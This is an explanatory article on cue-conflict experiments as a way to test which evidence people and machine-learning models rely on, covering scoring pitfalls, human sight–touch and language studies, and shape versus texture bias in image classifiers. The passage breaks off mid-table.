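# Cue-conflict experiments as a test of what a model relies on

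## How a cue-conflict experiment works

In a cue-conflict experiment, the experimenter gives a person or a computer model two cues that point to different answers and records which answer they give. A *cue* is any evidence that points to an answer, whether it is in the input or in what a model retains from training. For example, an animal's outline and the texture of its skin are both cues to its species. Psychologists developed the method to study human perception, and machine-learning researchers now use it on programs that label photographs, language models, and agents that carry out written instructions.

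Ordinary test items cannot show which of these cues a program uses, because the cues agree. In a normal photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate "cat", so a program that answers "cat" may have used either or both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons, in which the moons are smaller and tend to appear in different places from the stars. A program could sort them by shape, number of white pixels or location and get the same score on similar pictures. A simple network trained on these pictures learned to sort them by location.

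Near-perfect accuracy does not show which cue a model relies on. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained small language models on artificial documents that updated a fact, where the newest value was always the one that appeared least often. All 75 training runs reached at least 99.9% accuracy. When the researchers edited the documents so that the newest value was no longer the rarest, some models shifted towards the rare value and others away from it, even among runs that differed only in their random starting conditions.

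### The four conditions

A full design contains neutral items, items with only one cue, items whose cues agree and items whose cues conflict. If the task is to sort pictures into cats and elephants, a grey blob is a neutral item. A black silhouette of a cat gives only shape, and a patch of fur that fills the frame gives only texture. The cues agree in a picture of a furry cat and conflict in a picture of a cat with elephant skin, like the one that Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed to people and to image-recognition networks in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*.

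A model that relies on shape and one that relies on texture should give different answers only on the conflicting items. The other conditions are included to rule out misinterpretations of the result.

Neutral items show what a system does when it has no cue to rely on. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, gave a robot-control model gibberish in place of an instruction. In 10 to 13% of episodes, the model still completed the task the instruction would have specified, because it carried out one default task that was sometimes the right one. A good neutral item also resembles its conflict item as closely as possible. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a conflict prompt contains a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor". The neutral prompt gives the same definition to a word with weak associations.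 Both prompts have the same right answer and the same tempting wrong answer ("hospital"), so a difference in the results suggests that the familiar meaning of "doctor" caused it.

Single-cue controls show whether the system can recognise the losing cue at all. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, on colour words printed in ink of another colour. It picked the right ink colour about 20% of the time. When the researchers scrambled the letters into a meaningless string, about 78% of its answers matched the ink. CLIP could therefore recognise the colours, and its low score on the real words came from the conflicting word.

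Including items whose cues agree helps rule out the possibility that the artificial format, rather than the conflict, confuses the model. CLIP named both the word and the ink colour correctly when they matched, so coloured words alone did not confuse it.

The same layout works for language with little change. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tests how models work out which object a speaker means. The prompts use "this" or "that" alone, "my" or "your" alone, the two cues in agreement ("this… of mine") and the two in conflict ("this… of yours"). Studies of human perception often keep the conflict small. In a study of speech perception, *Cue Integration in Categorical Tasks*, the sound and lip movements differed so slightly that listeners would not notice, because the aim was to estimate how much weight people give each cue, not just which one prevails.

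Experimenters also have to vary which answer each cue points to. If texture always pointed to "elephant", a model that tended to answer "elephant" regardless of the image would appear to prefer texture. When the cues are pieces of text, their order matters too. In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave language models two incompatible descriptions of a mathematical rule in different formats, such as a formula and a list of examples. They ran every conflict in four versions, so that each format came first in half of them and described each rule in half of them.

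### The score

The usual summary of the conflict items is a ratio:

score for A = answers matching A ÷ (answers matching A + answers matching B)

When A is shape and B is texture, researchers call this measure *shape bias*. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis et al., 2026) extends it to any number of cues, with a denominator that counts every answer that matches any cue.

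Shape bias excludes answers that match neither cue, even when there are many. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on conflict images. It chose the shape's class for 11.7% of them and the texture's class for 48.4%, so its shape bias is 11.7 ÷ 60.1, or 19.5%. This calculation leaves out the other 39.9% of images, for which the network gave some third answer.

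Very different models can therefore get the same score. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model matching the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% gets the same ratio as one matching them on 80% and 20%. A score can also rise without more answers matching the favoured cue, simply because fewer match the other one.

A score near 50% can come from a system that gives the two cues equal weight or from one that recognises neither and guesses. Xie and Alanwar report a case between these two. They gave π0.5, another robot-control model, instructions that contradicted the task its surroundings suggested. It completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the task suggested by the scene in 30%, and neither in 42%. The score for the instruction is 48%, which looks like an even balance, although the most common outcome was failure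 at both tasks. Reporting the share of each outcome alongside the score avoids this problem. Experiments with free-text answers also need a category for replies that name both cues, such as "the word 'blue' is written in red".

### Winning, being necessary and being present

The question of what a model relies on can mean three different things, and a conflict score measures only one of them.

The ratio above measures *dominance*, which is how often one cue decides the answer when the cues disagree. Many papers call dominance bias or preference.

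*Dependence* is how much performance on ordinary items falls when a cue is removed or weakened. Researchers measure it by *suppression*, which means degrading one cue without adding a competing one, for instance by blurring a photograph to weaken its texture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that conflict images show which cue prevails but do not directly show how much success on ordinary images depends on each. A model may depend little on a cue that wins, or heavily on one that loses. A cue may win because it is conspicuous, as Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. A difficulty with suppression is that two ways of degrading a picture may destroy different amounts of useful information.

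Sometimes dominance and dependence do go together, and the cue that loses the conflict is also one the model doesn't need. In scenes whose layout already identified the task, one of Xie and Alanwar's robot models ignored a contradictory instruction almost every time, and it still succeeded 97 to 100% of the time when gibberish replaced the instruction.

A model can contain information about a cue even if that cue rarely determines its answer when cues conflict. A cue is *decodable* if a simple trained classifier, called a probe, can recover it from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Hermann and colleagues trained a probe on a late layer of a ResNet-50 that mostly answered by texture. The probe identified the shape in conflict images 66% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

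Decodability is weak evidence of use, though. Later stages of a model may not use what a probe finds, and the probe may detect something that merely accompanies the cue, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. To establish use, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) did this for a language model's estimate of how expert its conversation partner was. The estimate was easiest to decode at layer 8, but intervening there had no effect, while the same intervention past the model's midpoint changed the output. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found activations in an object-counting network that changed the answer when swapped, although probes could recover little of the count from them.

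### An invented example

A made-up classifier shows how much dominance and dependence can differ. Suppose it labels pictures as cats or elephants by adding up the support for each class. Shape adds 3 units to the class it indicates, and texture adds 4. The chance of choosing a class is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is that class's support minus the other's. This chance is 50% when d is 0, rises steeply as d increases, and levels off near 100%.

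| Item | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 against 0 | 50% for either class |
| Shape alone | 3 against 0 | 95.3% correct |
| Texture alone | 4 against 0 | 98.2% correct |
| Cues agree | 7 against 0 | 99.9% correct |
| Cues conflict | texture 4, shape 3 | texture wins 73% |
| Cues conflict, texture at half strength | texture 2, shape 3 | texture wins 27% |

In the standard conflict texture wins by 73 to 27, and it would be natural to conclude that the classifier runs mainly on texture. Yet removing texture from ordinary pictures lowers accuracy only from 99.9% to 95.3%, and removing shape lowers it to 98.2%. Either cue nearly suffices. When they agree, their total lies on the flat part of the curve, where the loss of 3 or 4 units makes little difference to accuracy. (Counted in errors the damage is more serious: from about one picture in 1,100 to one in 21 without texture, or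 one in 56 without shape. Dependence needs its scale stated too.)

The 73% score isn't enough to work out these losses, because it depends only on the gap between the two cues, which is 1 unit here, while accuracy on ordinary pictures depends on their sum. In a second classifier, shape might add 0.5 units and texture 1.5. Texture would still win 73% of conflicts, but removing it would cut accuracy on ordinary pictures from 88% to 62%. The two classifiers therefore differ greatly in dependence even though texture is equally dominant in both. Shape also adds its units to the sum on every picture, including those that texture wins, and a probe with access to the separate contributions would find them.

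In the last row of the table, the texture in the conflict pictures is half as strong, as if the elephant skin were printed more faintly, and texture's share of the wins falls from 73% to 27%. This result would lead a researcher to call the classifier shape-biased, even though the classifier has not changed and removing texture from ordinary pictures still does more harm than removing shape. Real networks show a similar effect in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), where every model's shape bias rose as the texture in the background of the test images became less prominent. A dominance figure therefore depends on the test items as well as the system, and it means little without some measure of *cue strength*, which is how well each cue identifies its answer when presented alone.

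The curve also suggests why small nuisances matter most when the cues are closely matched. If coming second in the prompt gives a cue an extra half unit of strength, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62% against an equal cue, but only from 98.2% to 98.9% when it already leads by 4 units. Wang and colleagues observed much the same pattern. In five of their six pairings of formats, 51 to 55% of the answers that matched either description matched the second one. The figure was 68% in the remaining pairing, where the formats were most evenly matched.

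Real cues may not add up like this. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) takes as its null hypothesis that cues have fixed weights that add, and describes how this could fail. The effect of one cue may depend on the presence of another, and the same evidence may push a judgment in opposite directions depending on who presents it. The four-condition design can test whether the cues add. Single-cue accuracies of 95.3% and 98.2% correspond to 3 and 4 units, which predict that the classifier will be 99.9% accurate when the cues agree and that texture will win 73% of the time when they conflict. If texture won 95% of the conflicts instead, the cues would be interacting, and their separate strengths would not be enough to predict how the classifier responds to both together.

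## Conflicts between cues in human perception and language

### Sight against touch

Psychologists set cues against each other long before anyone tested a computer model this way. In an influential early experiment, Rock and Victor (1964, *Vision and Touch*) asked people to hold an object while looking at it through a distorting lens, then draw it or pick out a matching object. Vision strongly dominated touch, and participants often did not notice any conflict.

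Hershberger and Misceo (1996), in *Touch dominates haptic estimates of discordant visual-haptic size* ("haptic" means "by touch"), describe the part that concerned size. People grasped a plastic square 25 mm wide through a silk cloth, which hid their hand, and looked at it for five seconds through a lens that made it look smaller. By sight alone, people judged it to be 15.8 mm wide. Those who had both held and seen it then chose a match by touch from a set of hidden squares, and their choices averaged 16.2 mm, which is 96% of the way from the felt size to the seen size.

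Rock and Victor took this to mean that the square felt as small as it looked. *Vision and Touch* (Scientific American, 1967) made a stronger claim in its summary line, that vision "completely dominates touch and even shapes it".

People in the earlier experiment may have ignored what their hand felt, because nobody had asked them to attend to it. They could have remembered how the square looked and used their fingers only to find another of that size. Hershberger and Misceo therefore told students to judge the size of each square, and gave them many trials with squares that averaged 50 mm by touch and 25 mm by sight. In one group, students learned only after examining a square whether they had to find its match by hand or by eye. Their matches averaged 43.2 mm by hand and 34.6 mm by eye. Each sense had more influence when students used it to answer, although the people and the squares were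 the same. Students who knew in advance how they would answer gave nearly the same figures, so it is unlikely that people were ignoring the other sense. An experimenter who had offered only one way of answering would have reported that one sense was dominant.

Hershberger and Misceo also found an older result with a misleading label. In a 1966 dissertation, Klein measured how far people's judgments moved from the felt size towards the seen size. The judgments of 18-year-olds moved 14% of the way, so touch dominated. Klein nevertheless called this a partial visual bias, and a later review repeated the phrase. The phrase is easy to misread because "bias" can mean either that a cue has some influence or that it has more influence than its rival.

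### Predicting the weights from noise

In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks published an experiment that predicted how much each sense would contribute to a conflict, using measurements that involved no conflict at all. The prediction rests on noise. If someone judges the same object many times, the judgments scatter, and their *variance* (the square of the standard deviation) measures how widely. A cue with low variance is reliable. The best way to combine two independent, unbiased estimates is to average them with weights in proportion to their reliability:

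weight of vision = (1/variance of vision) ÷ (1/variance of vision + 1/variance of touch)

Suppose that judgments of height have a standard deviation of 1 mm by sight and 2 mm by touch. The variances are then 1 and 4. Weighting each sense by the inverse of its variance gives vision a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and touch the remaining 0.2. An object that looks 58 mm tall and feels 55 mm tall should then seem to be 0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 55 = 57.4 mm tall. These weights are best in the sense that they give the combined estimate the lowest possible variance, 0.8. A plain average of the two senses would have a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the variance of 1 from sight alone.

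Ernst and Banks first tested each cue alone. Four people judged which of two raised bars, each about 55 mm tall and presented one after the other, was taller. They either saw the bars on a three-dimensional display or felt them through devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger. People could reliably detect a difference of about 8.5% of the height by touch. They could detect a difference of 4% by sight when the display was clean, but this threshold rose to 20% as the experimenters scattered the dots that made up the picture. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviations, so they can replace them in the formula. The resulting weight for vision is about 0.8 with the clean display and about 0.15 with the noisiest one.

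Then came the conflict. People now saw and felt the bar together, and its seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm. They compared it with a bar whose two heights agreed, and the experimenters found the height at which the two bars seemed equal. The weight follows from how far this matching height had moved from the felt height towards the seen one:

weight of vision = (matching height − felt height) ÷ (seen height − felt height)

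In the example above, this is (57.4 − 55) ÷ (58 − 55) = 0.8. The weights Ernst and Banks measured were close to the predicted weights at all four noise levels. People's judgments looked like visual dominance when the display was clean and like dominance by touch when it was very noisy. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each bar was present. None of the four participants had noticed a conflict.

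The theory also predicts that when the senses agree, as they do for ordinary objects, people judge height more precisely with both senses than with either alone. Ernst and Banks found this too, with thresholds close to the predicted ones. This connects how strongly a cue dominates in a conflict to how much people depend on it when the cues agree. In the example, taking away touch raises the variance from 0.8 to 1, while taking away vision raises it from 0.8 to 4. In general, for an observer who follows the rule, losing a cue of weight *w* multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − *w*). The weight measured in a conflict is therefore enough to calculate the proportional loss of precision from losing that cue when nothing conflicts. This inference, which was not possible for the invented classifier of cats and elephants, relies on evidence from the single-cue tests that people weight the cues by their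 reliability.

Reliability alone may not explain Rock and Victor's result. For vision to have a weight of 0.96, touch would have to be nearly five times as noisy as sight, but Ernst and Banks found it only about twice as noisy when they added no noise to the visual display. The comparison is rough because the objects and tasks were different, but it is possible that people in the 1964 study disregarded what they felt. Some researchers also doubt that perception works by weighing probabilities. Kemp, Cesanek and Domini (2025), in *Perceiving Depth from Texture and Disparity Cues*, argue for a non-probabilistic account of how people combine cues to depth.

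### Why the conflicts are small

Ernst and Banks never let the two heights differ by more than 11%. *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination* (Landy, Maloney and colleagues, 1995) explains the reasoning behind this practice, which it calls *perturbation analysis*. The experimenter shifts one cue slightly and measures how far the judgment shifts. The cue's weight is the shift in the judgment divided by the shift in the cue.

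Young, Landy and Maloney (1993), in *A perturbation analysis of depth perception from combinations of texture and motion*, used the method on pictures of a spotted cylinder that rocked back and forth. Both the foreshortening of the spots and their movement indicated the cylinder's depth, and the experimenters could set the two depths separately. In one series, they held the depth from motion at 6.6 cm and varied the depth from texture between 4.4 and 8.8 cm. The judged depth rose linearly, by 0.46 cm for each extra centimetre of texture depth. When the experimenters added noise to either cue, observers gave more weight to the other.

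A straight line could also appear if an observer followed texture on some trials and motion on others, because the average over many trials would still fall in between. Landy, Maloney and Young had checked for this in a preliminary experiment in 1990, reported in *Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule*. Such switching would make the answers more variable as the cues moved further apart, but they found no sign of that. Their data came from a single observer, one of the authors, whose texture weight fell from 0.62 to 0.41 and then 0.18 as the spots became more irregular. Most conflict tests of computer models don't allow this check. No animal category lies halfway between a cat and an elephant, so a choice between them cannot reveal a compromise. People mostly call the cat with elephant skin a cat, but the skin may still have influenced them.

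Experimenters keep the conflict small because a large one may change the weight observers give each cue, which is what the experiment is meant to measure. Cues in ordinary scenes always disagree a little because each is noisy, and averaging them is a good response. But if five cues put an object two metres away and a sixth puts it at twenty, the sixth is probably faulty, and a sensible observer gives it less weight or none. Landy and colleagues therefore advise caution about results from strongly conflicting displays, which may not reflect how people see under natural conditions. The evidence that people discount such cues was mixed, since the weights changed as the conflict grew in some of the experiments they review but not in others. With only two cues, experimenters also can't predict which one the observer will discount, because no third cue supports either.

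When Young and colleagues degraded a cue, the weights of texture and motion sometimes added up to clearly less than one. Landy and colleagues suggest that the remaining weight went to other cues that indicated less depth, such as the visible flatness of the screen. Degrading one cue can therefore strengthen the influence of another that the experimenter overlooked.

### When the conflict is too large

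A large gap between two signals is evidence that they come from different things. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, built this idea into a model and tested it with sight and hearing. A flash and a burst of noise occurred at the same moment, each at one of five positions spread over 20 degrees, and 19 people reported both positions. Sight was much more precise, with a standard deviation of 2.1 degrees against 9.2 for hearing. If people always merged the two signals, the reliability formula would give vision a weight of 0.95, and the sound should have seemed to come almost exactly from the flash. In fact, the flash shifted the sound's reported position far less than that, and its influence weakened as the gap grew.

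In the model, an observer considers two possibilities: the signals have one source, or they have two. If there is one source, the best estimate of the sound's position is the reliability-weighted average. If there are two, the observer should ignore the flash. The answer blends these in proportion to their probabilities:

judged position = *p* × (weighted average) + (1 − *p*) × (estimate from sound alone)

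Here *p* is the probability that the signals share a source, which depends on how far apart they seem to be. Before taking the positions into account, people behaved as if this probability was 28% on average. With the average fitted values, the model gives a *p* of about 39% when the observer senses both signals straight ahead, and about 8% when the observer senses one 10 degrees to the left and the other 10 degrees to the right. The model explained 97% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 56% for a model that always merged the signals. Because *p* falls smoothly as the signals seem farther apart, people do not switch abruptly from perceiving one object to perceiving two. The review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (2026) also describes partial merging at intermediate gaps.

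Whether conflicting cues influence each other depends on more than the size of the conflict. The lens experiments involved far larger conflicts than those of Ernst and Banks, yet sight and touch still influenced each other, presumably because people could see that they were looking at the square they were holding. It may also matter whether the cues come from the same sense. Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002), in *Combining Sensory Information*, concluded that people cannot help merging cues within one sense but can keep cues from different senses separate.

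Körding and colleagues also explain an odd result from an earlier experiment, in which people pointed to the sound and said whether it shared a source with the flash. When they said it did not, they tended to point too far away from the flash, as if it had repelled the sound. The model produces the same pattern without any repulsion. Hearing is noisy, and people report two sources mostly on trials when the noise has shifted the perceived location of the sound away from the flash, so looking only at those trials selects errors in that direction. Any experimenter who sorts answers by whether the participant noticed the conflict risks the same bias.

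The cat with elephant skin lies at the extreme end of this range, since its shape and texture conflict almost completely and natural photographs contain nothing like it. A network may process such a picture differently from an ordinary one. The human experiments give a reason to check for this before treating the network's score as the weight it gives to each cue.

### Word order against animacy

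Which cue wins can depend on the language a person speaks, even when the cues are clear. In conflict experiments from the early 1980s onward, Elizabeth Bates, Brian MacWhinney and their colleagues gave people simple sentences and asked which noun was doing the action. In "The cow kicks the pencil", word order and animacy (whether a noun names a living thing) both point to the cow. In "The pencil kicks the cow", word order points to the pencil and animacy to the cow. English speakers mostly chose the pencil, while Italian speakers, hearing the equivalent sentence in Italian, mostly chose the cow.

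Bates and MacWhinney explained this by what speakers had learned from their own language. In English, the noun before the verb nearly always names the one doing the action. Italian speakers often put the subject after the verb or leave it out, so position is a less reliable guide. In their competition model, a cue's strength reflects how often it is available and how often it is right.

Janet McDonald, working within the same approach, proposed that for experienced speakers the most important cases are those in which cues disagree. Suppose a child hears 1,000 sentences. In 950 of them, word order and animacy both point to the right noun. In the other 50 they conflict, and order is right in 45. Order is right in 99.5% of all the sentences and animacy in 95.5%, so they look about equally reliable, but when they conflict, order is right 90% of the time. A learner who adjusts only after a mistake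 will learn which cue is better almost entirely from those 50 sentences, and will come to favour word order strongly.

If models learn in a similar way, a few conflicts in the training data could determine which cue dominates. This would not explain which cue dominates when the training data contain no conflicts, as in Liao and Liang's experiment, where models trained in the same way came to rely on different cues.

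### Conflict measured as delay

All these experiments look at which answer people give, but John Ridley Stroop's 1935 experiment measured how long they took to answer. Participants took 110 seconds on average to name the ink colours of 100 words that spelled other colours, such as "red" in blue ink, and 63 seconds to name 100 plain patches of colour. Reading such words aloud and ignoring the ink took 43 seconds, only about two seconds longer than reading words in black. The words therefore slowed colour naming far more than the ink colours slowed reading.

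People usually name the ink correctly in this task, so counting their correct answers would miss most of the word's effect. But CLIP usually got the ink wrong in Teker and colleagues' version. Response times would not reveal the word's effect on a standard image network, because it does the same amount of computation for every picture. The closest substitute is the probability the network assigns to the right answer, which can fall when a conflicting cue is present even if the answer stays the same.

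## Shape against texture in image classifiers

### Two explanations of how networks see

Machine-learning researchers borrowed the term "shape bias" from psychologists, who had studied the preference for shape in children long before anyone looked for it in a network. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones gave two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults a made-up name for an unfamiliar object, then asked which other objects had the same name. The other objects resembled the first in some of shape, size and texture but not in all three. All three groups gave shape the most weight, and adults did so more strongly than children. The young children favored shape much more when they were applying a name than when they were just grouping objects.

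Many researchers assumed that image-recognition networks also recognise objects by shape. The usual kind, a convolutional neural network, passes small filters over a picture, then passes more filters over the results, and so on for many layers. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shape hypothesis" for the idea that early layers detect edges and later layers combine them into parts, such as wheels and windows, and finally into a whole object, such as a car. Consistent with this, visualisations of the later layers often highlighted parts of objects.

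Other findings suggested that texture, the local pattern of a surface, mattered more. Networks could still classify pictures after researchers destroyed the overall shape, but they were bad at recognising sketches. Networks called BagNets can only use small patches of a picture and cannot relate distant parts to each other. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its five best guesses for 70% of test photographs from ImageNet, the 1,000-category collection used to train most of these networks. Texture is therefore enough to do fairly well on ImageNet, but this does not show that an ordinary network relies on it.

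Geirhos and colleagues first removed one cue at a time. They tested people and four networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) on 160 photographs of objects against a white background. They also tested them on grey versions, black silhouettes and edge drawings of the same photographs. People and networks recognised almost all the photographs, in colour or in grey. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and worse still on edge drawings.

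The texture hypothesis predicts this result, but the unfamiliarity of drawings could also explain it. Networks tend to fail on any kind of picture that differs greatly from their training pictures, and these networks had trained on photographs. They might have used shape in photographs and still failed on drawings.

### The conflict images

To avoid this problem, the researchers needed pictures whose cues disagreed but whose fine detail still resembled that of a photograph. They made these by style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of a new picture until a trained network's activations match one source picture in layout and another in overall statistics, regardless of where each feature occurs. The result has the outlines of the first source and the texture of the second.

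The outlines came from the 160 photographs, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle, clock and truck. The surfaces came from 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so a bottle texture was a picture crowded with bottles. The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. The 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category did not count towards the score.

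The experiment used only photographs and textures that all four networks classified correctly. If a network can't recognise elephant skin, its failure to classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant isn't evidence that it prefers shape. This check works better for texture than for shape, because the texture pictures tested texture alone, while the photographs of objects contained both cues. A network could have classified a cat correctly by its fur. The silhouettes were a better control for shape, and the networks often misclassified them.

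Ten people classified all 1,280 images in sessions of 47 minutes. In each trial, a small square appeared for 300 milliseconds, then the image for 200, then a pattern of visual noise for another 200. (The paper's main text gives 300 milliseconds for the image, but only 200 fits the total length of a trial.) The noise was meant to limit feedback in the visual cortex, since the networks process an image in a single pass. People then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers asked them to click on the category they saw, without mentioning shape or texture, and assured them that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers grouped the networks' 1,000 labels into the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

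Shape bias, the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either cue, was 95.9% for people. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Much deeper networks also favoured texture, as did one trained on a different collection of photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. Kim and colleagues later questioned whether such images contain valid, separable cues.

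Two more groups of ten people saw the same images. One was told to report the shape, and the other to ignore the shape and report the texture. The shape group answered almost exactly like the first group, but the texture group still showed a substantial shape bias. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the texture group's answers and found that they named the right texture for only 14.2% of the images, compared with about 6% for guessing. Yet people recognised nearly all the texture pictures when they saw them alone. Perhaps they could not disregard the outline, or perhaps style transfer had made the textures harder to identify. If the textures were harder to identify, the human score of 95.9% partly reflects a weak texture cue. Testing people on the transferred textures without a competing outline would help distinguish these explanations.

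Geirhos and colleagues also made conflict images without style transfer, by cutting texture pictures to the outline of an object. People again classified the images mostly by shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker.

Other primates may not share the human preference for shape. Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, trained two macaques to choose between pairs of object categories in ordinary photographs, then tested them on the images from the 16-category experiment. When shape and texture agreed, the monkeys were right 80 to 89% of the time. When the cues conflicted, accuracy varied widely with the pairing and fell to 14% for elephant shapes with chair textures. Guessing would give 50%, so the texture seems to have drawn the monkeys to the wrong answer. The study is a conference abstract about two animals, and it gives no overall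 shape bias to compare with the human one.

### Changing the training

If texture is enough to do well on ImageNet, training on it does little to make a network learn anything else. Geirhos and colleagues tested this idea by creating Stylized-ImageNet, for which they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from about 79,000. A lemur keeps its outline but may have the brushwork of a landscape, so its texture no longer indicates its category. They used a faster style-transfer method than the one behind the conflict images, partly so that a network could not do well on the test just because it had trained on images made the same way.

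A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%, so the same architecture can learn to rely on either shape or texture, depending on its training pictures. Local patches were of little use on Stylized-ImageNet. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches had the right label among its top five for only 10% of the pictures, compared with 79% for the full ResNet-50.

Hermann and colleagues looked for the aspects of ordinary training that favour texture. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on conflict pictures, with the shape as the correct label, and both networks learned the task. Some of these pictures showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter, so the two cues differed only in scale. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

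One source of the texture bias was random cropping. To get more variety out of each photograph, programmers usually train a network on random portions of it, some as small as 8% of its area. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur and no outline. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

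Distorting the training pictures had a larger effect. Changing the colours, blurring and adding noise each raised the score, and all three together brought it to 36.1%. With larger crops, more frequent distortion and three times as much training, it reached 62.2%. The network trained this way chose the shape's category for 38.3% of the conflict images, up from 11.7%, and the texture's for 23.3%, down from 48.4%. Its accuracy on ImageNet also fell, to 71.1%.

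A network's training task had some effect on its shape bias, though that ratio can exaggerate the difference. A ResNet-50 that first learned to tell how far a picture had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, against 21.9% for one that learned to name objects from the start. But it gave the shape answer only slightly more often, for 14.2% of images instead of 13.5%. Its shape bias was higher mainly because it gave the texture answer less often, for 29.8% of images instead of 48.2%. The design of the network also mattered less than the training pictures. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system had shape biases between 14.9% and 36.7%, within the range of ordinary networks.

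### Shape information in texture-biased networks

Hermann and colleagues could also decode shape from AlexNet, another texture-biased network. Their probes of its convolutional layers identified the shape in conflict images more often (77.9%) than the texture (65.6%), although the network itself gave more texture answers. In ResNet-50, texture was easier to decode than shape, at 80.9%. Shape became harder to decode in the final stages of both networks, so some of the shape information seems to be lost shortly before the output.

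Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) provide stronger evidence in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, because they changed a network and observed how its answers changed. They took a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) trained on ordinary photographs. They kept its filters fixed and used stylised pictures to retrain only the numbers that scale and shift the filters' outputs. Out of 400 conflict images, the number that got shape answers rose from 63 to 130. The network evidently already had features that could support shape answers, but before the retraining they had little influence on its decisions.

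### Shape bias and robustness

Geirhos and colleagues argued that a network that relies on shape should cope better with distorted images, because noise, rain and snow easily disturb local texture but leave an object's outline fairly stable. Their network trained on Stylized-ImageNet was more accurate than the standard one on almost every distortion they tried, with the exception of blur. It approached human accuracy even though it hadn't been trained on any of these distortions.

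The results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of image corruption, were more mixed. Training on ordinary and stylised photographs together reduced the error from 76.7 to 69.3, on a scale that sets AlexNet's error at 100. But training on stylised photographs alone, which had produced the shape bias of 81%, gave an error of 77.3, slightly worse than training on ordinary photographs.

Stylising a photograph makes its texture uninformative, but it also adds variety to the training pictures, and either change might improve robustness. Mummadi and colleagues tried to separate these effects by training versions of ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet categories. They trained one version on edge maps, which are line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. Edge maps preserve shape and remove texture without adding a new style. They trained other versions on edge maps repainted in the style of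 paintings, or on blends of these with the original photographs. All versions also trained on ordinary photographs and reached about 87% accuracy on uncorrupted ones. The table gives their answers to 100 conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those answers, and their accuracy on corrupted photographs.

| Extra training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
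|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers without improving robustness. The blended pictures led to fewer than half as many shape answers as the edge maps but produced the most robust network. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes networks robust, and that the higher shape bias is mostly a by-product.

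They rank the networks by the number of shape answers, which puts the one trained on edge maps above the one trained on stylised photographs. The ratio reverses this order because the network trained on stylised photographs gave only two texture answers, and for 64 of the 100 images it gave neither a shape nor a texture answer. Their conclusion holds on either measure, since training on edge maps raised the ratio from 22% to 75% but did not improve robustness. The ratios are rough because they are based on so few images.

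Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, made a broader comparison of 48 networks. All were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, and they differed only in how they had trained. Five of them give an idea of the spread:

| Training | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% |
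| A newer general-purpose recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% | 28.4% |
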